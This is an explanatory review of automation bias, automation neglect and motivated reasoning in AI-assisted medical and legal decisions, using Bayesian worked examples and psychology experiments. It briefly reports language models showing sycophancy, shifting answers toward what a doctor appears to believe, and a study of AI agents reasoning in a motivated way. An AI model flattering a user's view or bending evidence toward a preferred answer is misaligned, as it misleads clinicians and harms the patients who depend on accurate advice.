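# Motivated reasoning and evidence weighting in AI-assisted decisions

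## What automation bias and motivated reasoning are

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or analysis but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use these systems to read scans, and judges use them to estimate whether a defendant will return to court. The system's output is advice, which the person has to weigh against everything else they know. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves relative to other evidence. Automation neglect means giving it less weight than it deserves relative to one's own information. Motivated reasoning means searching for, judging or weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach or protect. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of harm from automation bias that range from false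 legal accusations to death.

### One diagnosis, four ways of reaching it

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever and a cough. Most of the coughs she has seen this winter were viral, but she hears a crackle at the base of one lung and suspects pneumonia, so she orders a chest X-ray and a blood test. An AI system reads the X-ray and labels it clear. The blood test shows a level of inflammation that fits either pneumonia or a viral infection. She decides that the patient does not have pneumonia and sends him home.

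She may be weighing the evidence correctly. If the system rarely misses pneumonia in patients like this one, a "clear" label should lower her suspicion a good deal, and one faint crackle may not be enough to raise it again. The standard measure of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ambiguous blood test has a ratio close to one, so it should hardly change her suspicion.

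Automation bias could lead her to the same conclusion. Suppose she knows the system misses one pneumonia in three. She should still give the crackle as much weight as before, but she stops thinking about it once the label appears on the screen.

She might also have shown confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. In that case, she would have come to the bedside thinking that this winter's coughs are viral and read the blood test as another sign of a virus, even though she had no stake in the answer.

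In motivated reasoning, she does have a stake in the answer. The wards are full and admitting the patient would mean an hour on the phone looking for a bed, so she would like him to be well enough to go home. She treats the system's "clear" label as decisive, although last week, when the same system gave a result that contradicted a diagnosis she had already announced to a family, she remarked on how often it is wrong.

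The patient's chart would look the same in all four cases. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, argues that software that updates honestly from a strong prior belief can reach the same conclusion as software that searches for support for the answer it favours, so an observer has to examine the steps in between. The same holds for people. Yang's two signs of motivated reasoning are searching harder when the evidence is unwelcome and judging a method by whether its result suits. To assess the doctor's reasoning, an observer would need to know whether she would have asked for a second reading had the system flagged a shadow, and whether the same blood result would have worried her more on a day with empty beds.

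### Automation bias and its neighbours

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how this affected flight crews. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues put professional pilots through flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for errors that arise when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

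These errors take two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong automated advice without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The form can depend on how the system displays its results. If the X-ray system prints "no pneumonia" and the doctor wrongly accepts it, she commits an error of commission. If the system only draws boxes around abnormalities and draws none, missing the same pneumonia is an error of omission.

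In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Because the instruments were always right, students should have given the contradicted directives no weight, so Skitka can call following them a bias rather than a reasonable gamble.

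The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, so removing the aid would have caused more errors than it prevented. Skitka's students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. This doesn't fit well with the definition of automation bias as a tendency to over-trust automated suggestions, which Van Zyl (2026) gives in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* and many writers on medicine share. Instead, students who felt they had handed over the job, agreeing that the aid let them "off-load responsibility", made more errors of both kinds.

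A follow-up with 144 students tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" next to each directive, and telling students they must verify directives made no difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is a failure to monitor. A complacent doctor no longer opens the X-ray, because the system has been right for months. A doctor with automation bias in the strict sense opens it, sees a faint shadow and accepts the system's label anyway. Skitka drew a similar distinction between two explanations for errors of commission. People may stop looking for other evidence once the directive arrives, or they may notice that evidence and discount it. The remedies differ because the first doctor needs a reason to look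 at the X-ray, while the second needs a better idea of how much weight to give the label.

Economists use the terms more exactly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as over-weighting the AI's information relative to one's own, and automation neglect as under-weighting it. The paper also describes a separate mistake, signal dependence neglect, which is treating the AI's advice and one's own reading as independent when both rest partly on the same facts. If the doctor finds the X-ray clear and then treats the system's label as an independent second opinion, she counts some of the evidence in the image twice.

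Automation neglect is narrower than a general distrust of algorithms (algorithm aversion). The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did shift towards the AI's predictions, but by too little. A doctor may have no objection to algorithms but overrate her own ability to hear a crackle in a patient's lungs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists confidence in one's own ability as a separate reason for setting advice aside. Reliance is also a behaviour, so it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option available. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak evidence of how much weight people give to advice.

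The same profession can struggle with both too much and too little reliance on AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) quoted Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, as saying, "We're stuck between distrust and dependence".

### Belief and desire

Automation bias concerns the source of a piece of evidence, while confirmation bias and motivated reasoning concern which conclusion it supports. Confirmation bias favors conclusions people already believe, and motivated reasoning favors conclusions they want to be true. These two are hard to tell apart in experiments. In the 1970s, critics argued that in every experiment said to show wishful reasoning, people might have drawn flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely. Some theorists thought no experiment could settle the question.

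In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda asked how a wish could affect reasoning and separated two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer and picks the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and picks the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. They accept that answer only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so they search memory for supporting facts and rules and, if need be, combine them into new arguments. Someone who wants to believe they will succeed at university, for example, remembers their good grades more readily than their bad ones, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life.

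The reasoner does not notice that the search was one-sided, and so keeps what Kunda, following earlier work, calls an "illusion of objectivity". But the need for a justification also limits the bias, because strong evidence will often force people to accept a conclusion they don't want. The doctor who wants to send her patient home can read an ambiguous blood test as supporting that decision, but a plainly abnormal result would make this hard. On this account, clear advice from a decision-support system might stop someone from reaching a convenient conclusion, or it might give them the justification they lacked.

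Kunda also reviewed evidence that accuracy goals reduce some biases. In a simulated murder trial, people who expected to justify their verdict to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they had heard first. The expectation had no effect on judgment if it came after people had seen the evidence. Accountability does not correct every bias, because people who lack a better method, or who think a faulty one is good, may only apply the faulty one more thoroughly.

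Not everyone distinguishes belief from desire when defining motivated reasoning. Yang, for example, counts selective use of evidence to protect a prior belief as motivated reasoning, even if the person does not want the belief to be true. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior views or stereotypes and disregarding it when it does not. The term is useful when a study cannot tell whether belief or desire is the cause, because it does not assume either.

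### The systems that doctors and judges consult

The image classifier in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of a range of conditions. Its only input was the X-ray, while the radiologist could also have the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results. This extra information is the usual argument for keeping a person in charge.

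Alert systems monitor data, such as a patient's chart, and interrupt staff when something crosses a threshold. They carry a particular risk of omission errors, because staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. Risk scores condense a record into a number or a category. In criminal courts, they usually come from risk assessment instruments, which score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The judge must then weigh that score against the lawyers' arguments and the details of the charge.

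Language models answer in prose. For example, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built one for dermatology that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and adds citations to its answer. Models of this kind can show sycophancy, a tendency to shift answers toward what the user appears to believe or want. If a doctor types "I think this is viral, do you agree?", the model may repeat her opinion in better wording.

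### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that a person complements a system only by overriding its wrong recommendations and no others. Assessing reliance therefore requires knowing which overrides were right and what the person would have decided alone, not just how many overrides there were.

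Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that are now common. The person answers first, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Researchers set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed, since nobody can tell from those whom the person relied on. From the disagreements they calculate:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
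- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Two hypothetical doctors each read the same 100 X-rays with advice from an AI system. Each doctor's first answer matches the advice in 60 cases, and that shared answer is right in 55 of them. In 25 cases the doctor is wrong and the advice is right, and in the other 15 the doctor is right and the advice is wrong. Each doctor's first answer is therefore right in 70 cases, and the system's advice is right in 80.

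| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by right advice (of 25) | 15 (60%) | 25 (100%) |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice (of 15) | 12 (80%) | 2 (13%) |
| Final answers correct, if agreed answers stand (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

Both doctors get the same final score, and both beat the system alone. Yet Doctor B is close to rubber-stamping, and would do badly with a system that erred more often. An older approach checks only whether final answers follow right advice and reject wrong advice. By that measure, Doctor A would get credit for accepting 70 of 80 right recommendations, although in 55 of those the system only confirmed what the doctor already thought. In a real group of 46 physicians using the dermatology model, Chanda and colleagues found 64.3% on the first measure and 64.6% on the second.

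Researchers have not agreed on how to measure reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach and ten used the pair of measures above. The two approaches can classify the same event differently. When the person and the system are both wrong and the person stays wrong, the older approach counts the case as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it.

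Neither measure tests directly for bias, because both score decisions by their outcomes, and the doctor does not know which advice is wrong when she decides. If the system's errors look just like its successes, even ideal weighing will sometimes lead her to give up a right answer. Schemmer and colleagues accept that a perfect score on both measures is mostly theoretical. The measures are also harder to apply to a language model's prose, which may be right about the diagnosis and wrong about the dose. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this line of research typically studied models that predict a single label, which a person can accept or reject.

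### What each kind of evidence can establish

Probability theory provides a benchmark for how much weight a clear X-ray label deserves. Without one, nobody can say whether the doctor gives the label too much or too little weight.

Controlled experiments come closest to showing causes, because the experimenter knows the right answer, decides when the advice will be wrong, and can vary one thing at a time. Their weakness is realism, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. Experiments without AI also matter, because they offer the cleanest ways to give people a reason to want a particular answer.

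Researchers can run the same AI system many times on identical data and change only the description, which is close to impossible with people. Yang did this 1,800 times. In one task, Yang told AI agents that the same numbers were about vaccination, an unnamed exposure or alcohol.

Court and hospital records cover decisions with real stakes, but they rarely preserve what the judge or doctor thought before seeing the advice, so researchers usually cannot calculate the two measures from them. The records also lack some outcomes, and these are not missing at random. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, no one learns whether that person would have come back to court. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

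Interviews can reveal considerations that no database records, such as fear of blame or a shortage of beds. But they are poor evidence about motivated reasoning because, if Kunda is right, people who engage in it sincerely believe they weighed things fairly. Case reports of failures can prove that an error happened and sometimes show how, but not how often, because nobody writes a report when a doctor looks again and catches the error.

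## How much weight advice deserves: the Bayesian standard

Suppose a doctor examines a patient with a cough and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. An AI system then flags the patient's X-ray. How far her estimate should move depends on how often the system flags patients who have pneumonia and how often it flags patients who don't. Say it flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. Among 100 patients like this one, 30 have pneumonia, and the system flags 27 of them, along with 14 of the other 70. So 27 of the 41 flagged patients have pneumonia, and her estimate should rise to about 66%.

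Bayes' rule gives the same answer with less counting. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The doctor's 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A flag is 4.5 times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if he doesn't (90% divided by 20%), so its likelihood ratio is 4.5. She multiplies her prior odds, those she held before the flag, by this ratio to get posterior odds of 1.93, or a probability of 66%. If the system had not flagged the X-ray, the ratio would have been 10% divided by 80%, and her estimate should have dropped to 5%.

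Whether to treat the patient also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If treating someone without pneumonia is as bad as missing a case, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 50%. The median radiologist in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, which lowers the threshold to 33%. If this doctor considers the two mistakes equally bad, she would send the patient home at 30% and should treat him at 66%.

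### Two weights

People rarely update by exactly the right amount. To describe their errors, Agarwal and colleagues adapted a formula from the economist David Grether. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into a sum, and each part of the sum can then have its own weight:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's advice + d × log odds from one's own information

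The doctor's own information includes everything behind her 30%, such as the crackle in the patient's lung and how common pneumonia is this winter. If b and d are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. If b is 2, she squares the flag's likelihood ratio, as if two independent systems had each flagged the X-ray, and ends up at 90%. If b is 0.3, she treats a ratio of 4.5 as if it were about 1.6, ends up at 40%, and sends the patient home.

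In this formula, automation bias means that b is greater than d, and automation neglect means that b is less than d. These definitions compare the two weights with each other, not with the ideal value of 1. A doctor with a b of 0.8 and a d of 0.5 underweights the flag, but she underweights her own doubts even more. She ends up at 69%, slightly above the right answer, and her error counts as automation bias because her b is greater than her d.

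For the radiologists, the best-fitting model had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, which is strong automation neglect. With those weights, the doctor would end up at 41%. A low b can mean that someone combines evidence badly, or that they underrate the AI's accuracy and so give its advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which of these explains their result.

Signal dependence neglect is a different kind of mistake. Suppose the doctor based her 30% estimate partly on a faint shadow she saw on the X-ray. The shadow also tends to set off the system, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Among patients with a shadow like this, the system flags 90% of those with pneumonia and 45% of those without. Given what she already knows, the flag's likelihood ratio is only 2, so her estimate should rise to 46%. If she uses the system's general ratio of 4.5, she reaches 66% and treats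 the patient. She can make this mistake even if her b and d are both one, because the error is in the ratio she puts into the formula.

### When misweighing makes advice harmful

Suppose the doctor sees 200 patients like this one, 60 of whom have pneumonia. Without advice, she sends all 200 home and misses the 60 cases. If she gets advice, the number of mistakes she makes depends on how she weighs it.

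| | Estimate after a flag | Treats flagged patients? | Mistakes per 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 60 |
| **Flag independent of her own reading** | | | |
| Correct weight | 66% | Yes | 34 |
| Too little weight (b = 0.3) | 40% | No | 60 |
| Too much weight (b = 2) | 90% | Yes | 34 |
| **Flag overlapping with her own reading** | | | |
| Correct weight | 46% | No | 60 |
| Overlap ignored | 66% | Yes | 69 |

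The doctor who gives the flag too little weight wastes the advice, but on average she does no worse than she would have done alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for any advice and any threshold, provided that a low b is her only error. Her estimate moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If it crosses the threshold, the correct estimate must have crossed it too, so she is right to change her decision. If it doesn't, she decides as she would have without the advice. A false flag may still harm an individual patient.

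The proof requires d to equal one, except at a threshold of 50%, where only the ratio of the two weights affects the decision. The radiologists' d of 0.88 is close to one, so the result applies to them only approximately.

Giving advice too much weight has no such guarantee. In the table it doesn't change the decision, because the correct estimate was already above 50%. But suppose a weaker flag, also independent of the doctor's own reading, has a likelihood ratio of 2. It should raise her estimate from 30% to 46%, and she should still send the patient home. With a b of 2, she reaches 63% and treats him. Overweighting is most dangerous when advice is moderately informative, since very strong advice would justify changing the decision anyway.

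Ignoring overlap can also make decisions worse than they would be without advice. In the table, the doctor makes nine more mistakes with the system than without it, although the system is informative and she gives it what looks like the proper weight.

Overlap can even reverse what a piece of advice means. Suppose the system gives this patient a 40% chance of pneumonia. Taken alone, that is a reason to worry, because it is well above the average for all patients. But if the system usually gives 70% to patients with a shadow this obvious, 40% is a reason for the doctor to worry less. If she ignores the overlap, she will update in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way taken alone and the other way once combined with what the radiologist already knew.

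### Overlap and trust

Two 2026 papers by the same six researchers develop this idea. The first, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), splits the effect of advice into the value of what the AI adds to the person's existing knowledge and a penalty for using the advice badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

The added value can be high even when neither the person nor the AI is much use alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Because the disease is so rare, a flag from either one raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both are reacting to the same smudge on an image, the second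 flag may add nothing. The chance would then still be 6.5%, but a doctor who ignored the overlap would put it at 83.1%.

Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They argue that this share may not fall as AI improves. A better system that extracts more evidence from the same images and records will find both things the doctor has missed and things she has seen, in about the same proportion as before. The share can change if the system gets a new source of data or the doctor changes what she looks at. A system's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a particular doctor.

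The second paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), adds trust, a multiplier on the weight a person gives the AI's evidence. It uses this to work out whether the person alone, the AI alone or the two together would be most accurate. One example is a person who trusts the AI fully, already has 90% of its evidence and completely ignores that overlap. She is more accurate alone if the AI's evidence is less than 80% as informative as her own. If it is more than about 107% as informative, the AI is more accurate alone. The two together are more accurate than either one alone only between those points.

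Halving her trust widens this range to between 60% and about 105%, because double-counting does less damage when she gives the AI less weight. Too little trust can partly make up for ignoring overlap. If the doctor in the table ignores the overlap but also has a b of 0.3, she ends up at 40%. This is closer to the correct 46% than the 66% she would reach with full trust, and she makes the right decision. Training her to trust the system more, without also teaching her about overlap, would make her decisions worse.

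Low trust makes joint decisions worse when the AI is strong. If the overlap is 50% and the person fully trusts the AI, the AI alone does better than the two together once its evidence is 162% as informative as hers. If she trusts it half as much, this happens at 141%.

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The workers gave the AI about 29% of the weight it deserved, close to the radiologists' b of 0.26. The best-fitting model for the radiologists assumed that they ignored overlap completely, but Kong and colleagues rejected that assumption for the crowd workers. They could not tell how well the workers allowed for overlap, partly because there was so little, an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

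Kong and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the workers had followed a rule. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. The rule would have raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The researchers explain that the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule could not. Any formula that reduces written advice to a single number has this weakness.

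### A weight that depends on the answer

So far, the doctor has given a flag the same weight whether or not she likes it. If her reasoning is motivated, b can change with the answer she wants. When she hopes to prove a sceptical colleague wrong, she gives the flag its full weight, reaches 66% and treats the patient. When the wards are full, she gives an identical flag for an identical patient half its weight (b = 0.5), reaches 48% and sends him home.

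Researchers who averaged the two days would estimate her b at 0.75 and report mild automation neglect. To detect the motive, they would have to compare how she responds to welcome advice with how she responds to unwelcome advice.

Even that comparison may not be enough to identify motivated reasoning, because an honest reasoner with a different prior can reach the same conclusion. Suppose a second doctor has seen very little pneumonia this winter and puts the patient's chance at 10%. The flag should raise his estimate to 33%, and he would be right to send the patient home, even if he is short of beds.

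*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* models people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. Each such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no such motive but a different prior, who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any evidence. Under this model, comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same information therefore cannot show that either group is motivated. Likewise, finding priors that would make someone's beliefs reasonable does not show that the person had no motive.

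Suppose the doctor's wish for the patient to be well divides her odds that the patient has pneumonia by about 2.1. Her estimate falls from 30% to 17%, and the flag then raises it to 48%. Someone who honestly started at 17% would also end up at 48%. If the wish is already affecting her estimate before the flag, asking for it then doesn't help, because she will say 17%.

Asking what she thinks of the system might not help either. A doctor who sincerely believed that it flagged 42% of patients without pneumonia, instead of 20%, would also reach 48%. But her low opinion of the system may come from what she wants. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little proposes that people distort beliefs they have no direct stake in, such as how accurate a test is, when those beliefs affect a conclusion they do care about.

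### Separating motives from priors

One approach is to measure every input to Bayes' rule. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, did this in an experiment on political facts and concluded that people learn as "cautious Bayesians". This approach measures how far people depart from the rule, but they can depart from it for reasons other than motivated reasoning.

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered questions on topics such as crime, upward mobility and racial discrimination, each time giving a number they thought was equally likely to be above or below the true answer. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Participants did not know which, and had to estimate the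 chance that the source was truthful.

Someone who thinks that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely to be true should expect each source to say "higher" half the time. The message therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, so it shouldn't change anyone's view of the source, whatever they believed about crime beforehand. Yet participants rated messages favouring their party's position as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages against it. Their ratings on politically neutral topics fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

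This design also rules out simple over- or underweighting. In the formula of Agarwal and colleagues, b multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is zero for an uninformative message, so the person's belief should not change whatever the value of b. Thaler instead models the motive as a separate term added to the log odds, as if the person had received an extra signal favouring the answer they prefer.

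Earlier researchers usually gave people informative good and bad news and checked whether the good news had more effect. Of eight such studies Thaler cites, three found that it did and five did not. People tend to underreact to all news in these experiments, which makes a smaller effect of motive hard to detect. Thaler's method avoids this problem, but it measures an average difference across many judgments, so it cannot show that a particular person's judgment was motivated. It also depends on people honestly reporting the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. Thaler checked whether misreporting could explain the results and found that it did not.

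Another test uses the order of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, order makes no difference, because multiplying the doctor's odds by 4.5 and then by 2 gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order. But if information gives a person a reason to want a certain answer, it can affect how they read whatever comes afterwards. Little and Nunnari (2025) built an experiment on this idea in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* They randomly varied the partisanship of real endorsements for ballot propositions and when participants learned about them. An order effect could come from poor memory, so it is better evidence of a motive if it changes direction with the answer the person wants.

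An honest reasoner may have good grounds to check one result more carefully than another. Extra searching after unwelcome evidence, one of the signs of motivated reasoning that Yang looks for in AI agents, can therefore mislead. After a flag, the doctor's estimate is 66%, and a second reading could easily push it below 50%. Without a flag, her estimate is 5%, and a second reading would rarely change her decision. She should be more willing to ask for a second reading after a flag, even if she has no preference about the diagnosis. To show a motive, researchers would need to find uneven checking in cases where a second reading was equally worthwhile.

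### When advice changes the cost of a mistake

A doctor can also follow advice without believing it. If she sends a flagged patient home and he turns out to have pneumonia, she may face an investigation or a lawsuit that she would have avoided if the system had agreed with her. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, call this recommendation dependence. The recommendation becomes a default, and mistakes from departing from it harm the decision-maker more than mistakes from following it. The added penalty may come from an institution, as when an override triggers an audit or exposes a judge to criticism. It may also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more keenly than equal gains and may measure losses relative to the recommendation.

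In their model, the decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as treating the patient, and a risky one, such as sending him home. The chance of pneumonia at which the doctor should switch to the safe action is:

threshold = cost of needless treatment ÷ (cost of needless treatment + cost of a missed case)

When the system recommends treatment, the doctor adds her personal penalty for a missed case to the denominator of this fraction. If all three costs are equal, her threshold falls from 50% to 33%. In the example where the flag overlaps with her own reading, she may allow for the overlap perfectly and reach the correct 46%, but she will now treat the patient because 46% is above her new threshold. This looks like automation bias to an observer, even though b and d are both one.

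The penalty can also hide automation neglect. A doctor with a b of 0.3 reaches only 40% after the independent flag, but this is above her new threshold, so she follows the advice. Researchers therefore cannot tell from override rates how much weight doctors give a system's advice. To separate belief from fear of blame, they have to ask for a probability as well as a decision, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

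McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes people follow recommendations more often and leads to worse decisions overall. People set aside their own observations, and in extreme cases they depart from a recommendation only when they are certain. The distortion tends to matter most in hard cases, where any choice carries a real chance of error. In some settings, every way of giving recommendations is worse than giving none. Without the penalty, the extra information would never worsen the decisions of someone who interpreted the recommendations correctly.

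Teaching the doctor about likelihood ratios, a remedy for misjudged evidence, wouldn't help here because her estimate is already correct. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should make a recommendation less often if people are afraid to override it. It should sometimes recommend the risky option even where the best design would have recommended the safe one without the penalty. They also suggest a "don't know" option when the algorithm is unsure, so that the doctor could use her own judgment without having to override a default.

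People may treat a high risk score as a recommendation even when nobody intended it as one. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose withholding scores in some borderline cases. Withholding a score loses information, so it helps only if the score would have distorted the decision more than it informed it. Kong and colleagues also recommend withholding advice when the AI is weak and repeats much of what the person already knows, because the person is then likely to count the same evidence twice.

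## How people reweigh evidence toward a conclusion: experiments without AI

Experiments suggest that as people approach a conclusion, they come to see the evidence for it as stronger and the evidence against it as weaker. Psychologists call this a coherence shift and have studied it most closely in mock legal cases. It departs from Bayes' rule, under which a doctor, for example, weighs each finding and then works out the diagnosis, without letting the diagnosis change the weight of the findings.

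### A libel case with six disputes

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students to act as judges in an invented libel suit. A company called Quest was suing Jack Smith, a shareholder who had posted a negative message about it online shortly before it went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points: whether the message was well-founded, whether it caused the collapse, whether Smith acted out of spite, whether he broke a company rule, whether the law should regulate online speech, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper (which libel law covers) or a telephone system (which it doesn't).

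The basic experiment had four steps:

1. Before hearing about the case, students rated the same six issues in separate short descriptions of other people and companies. The scale ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).
2. They spent three to five minutes on an unrelated task.
3. They read the facts and arguments of the Quest case, gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it.
4. They rated the six issues again, this time as arguments in the case.

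Six students changed sides partway through, and Holyoak and Simon left them out of the main analysis. The researchers scored the other students' ratings so that positive numbers favoured Quest.

| Average rating | Found for Quest (26 students) | Found for Smith (22 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the case | 0.37 | −0.20 |
| After the verdict | 1.42 | −1.56 |

The even split suggests a close case, yet 75% of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

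The gap in the second row could arise from ordinary reasoning, since students who thought Quest had better arguments should have found for Quest. The correlations between the six ratings are harder to explain that way. Whether Smith acted out of spite has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, yet the correlation between students' ratings of those two points rose from 0.03 before the case to 0.47 afterwards. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, two were significantly positive before the case and 20 were afterwards.

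Holyoak and Simon tested whether the students had reached a verdict first and then adjusted their ratings to justify it. They told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling in a related case before deciding. While waiting, these students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments, and their ratings had already shifted about as far as they ever would. Stating a leaning is a small commitment, but six of the 30 later switched sides, so the leanings were not firm decisions.

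People may not notice the shift because they misremember their earlier views. In a second experiment, 19 students tried to recall their original ratings a week after giving a verdict. Those who had found for Smith recalled an average rating of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Those who had found for Quest recalled theirs almost exactly, and the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes a later experiment in which people made similar errors even though the researchers paid them for accurate recall.

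### How a verdict can change the evidence

Simon and Read explain coherence shifts with a network model. Each belief about a case has a strength, which is positive if the person accepts it and negative if they reject it. Beliefs that support each other have a link with a positive weight, and beliefs that conflict have a link with a negative weight. The coherence of the whole set is a sum over all the linked pairs:

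coherence = sum of (strength of one belief × weight of the link × strength of the other belief)

The strengths change until this sum is as high as the links allow. Suppose a doctor has almost ruled out pneumonia, a strength of −0.8, but half believes she heard a crackle in the patient's lung, a strength of 0.3. A crackle supports pneumonia, so the link between them is positive. If its weight is 1, the pair contributes −0.24 to the sum. Coherence improves by the same amount, with the pair contributing +0.24, whether she accepts pneumonia at 0.8 or keeps her diagnosis and decides that the crackle was probably nothing, at −0.3.

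Simon and Read consider the process useful most of the time. For example, it lets a reader make out a word with smudged letters, because a reader who recognises the word can infer the letters.

If the model is right, a new fact should also change how people rate unrelated evidence. Experimenters can test this by choosing who learns the fact, which gives stronger evidence than comparing people who chose different verdicts. In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon described Smith either as a conscientious investor or as a financial shark who ruined companies to buy them cheaply. The description changed students' views of his motive, as it should have, but it also changed their ratings of the other five points, including the importance of free speech online.

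Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, used a case about an employee accused of theft. The suspect had repaid a debt soon after the theft. He said the money came from his sister, who owned a flower shop, and that he couldn't prove it because florists usually deal in cash. Adding DNA evidence against him changed how participants rated an eyewitness and an alibi, and even what they believed about florists.

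Some of this reweighing is sound. If DNA puts the suspect at the scene, an eyewitness who named him was probably right. But treating the eyewitness's added credibility as further proof of guilt counts the DNA twice, because the added credibility came from it. This is the same error as in signal dependence neglect. Similarly, a doctor who sees an AI system flag pneumonia might become surer of the crackle she heard and then believe she has two independent signs of disease.

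### Taking a side

In the experiments described so far, participants chose their own verdicts. When Simon, Snow and Read assigned each participant a verdict, the assignment strongly affected how participants rated the evidence.

*Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) tested whether this effect persists once people have a reason to be neutral. The researchers adapted the theft case and randomly assigned 149 students in Germany to act as interns for the prosecution or the defence. The students rated the strength of similar evidence in everyday stories, read the case and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. Once their work as advocates had ended, the researchers offered them €5 for correctly predicting how a real court would decide on the same evidence. The researchers had already asked four judges at a German regional court, and three said they would convict.

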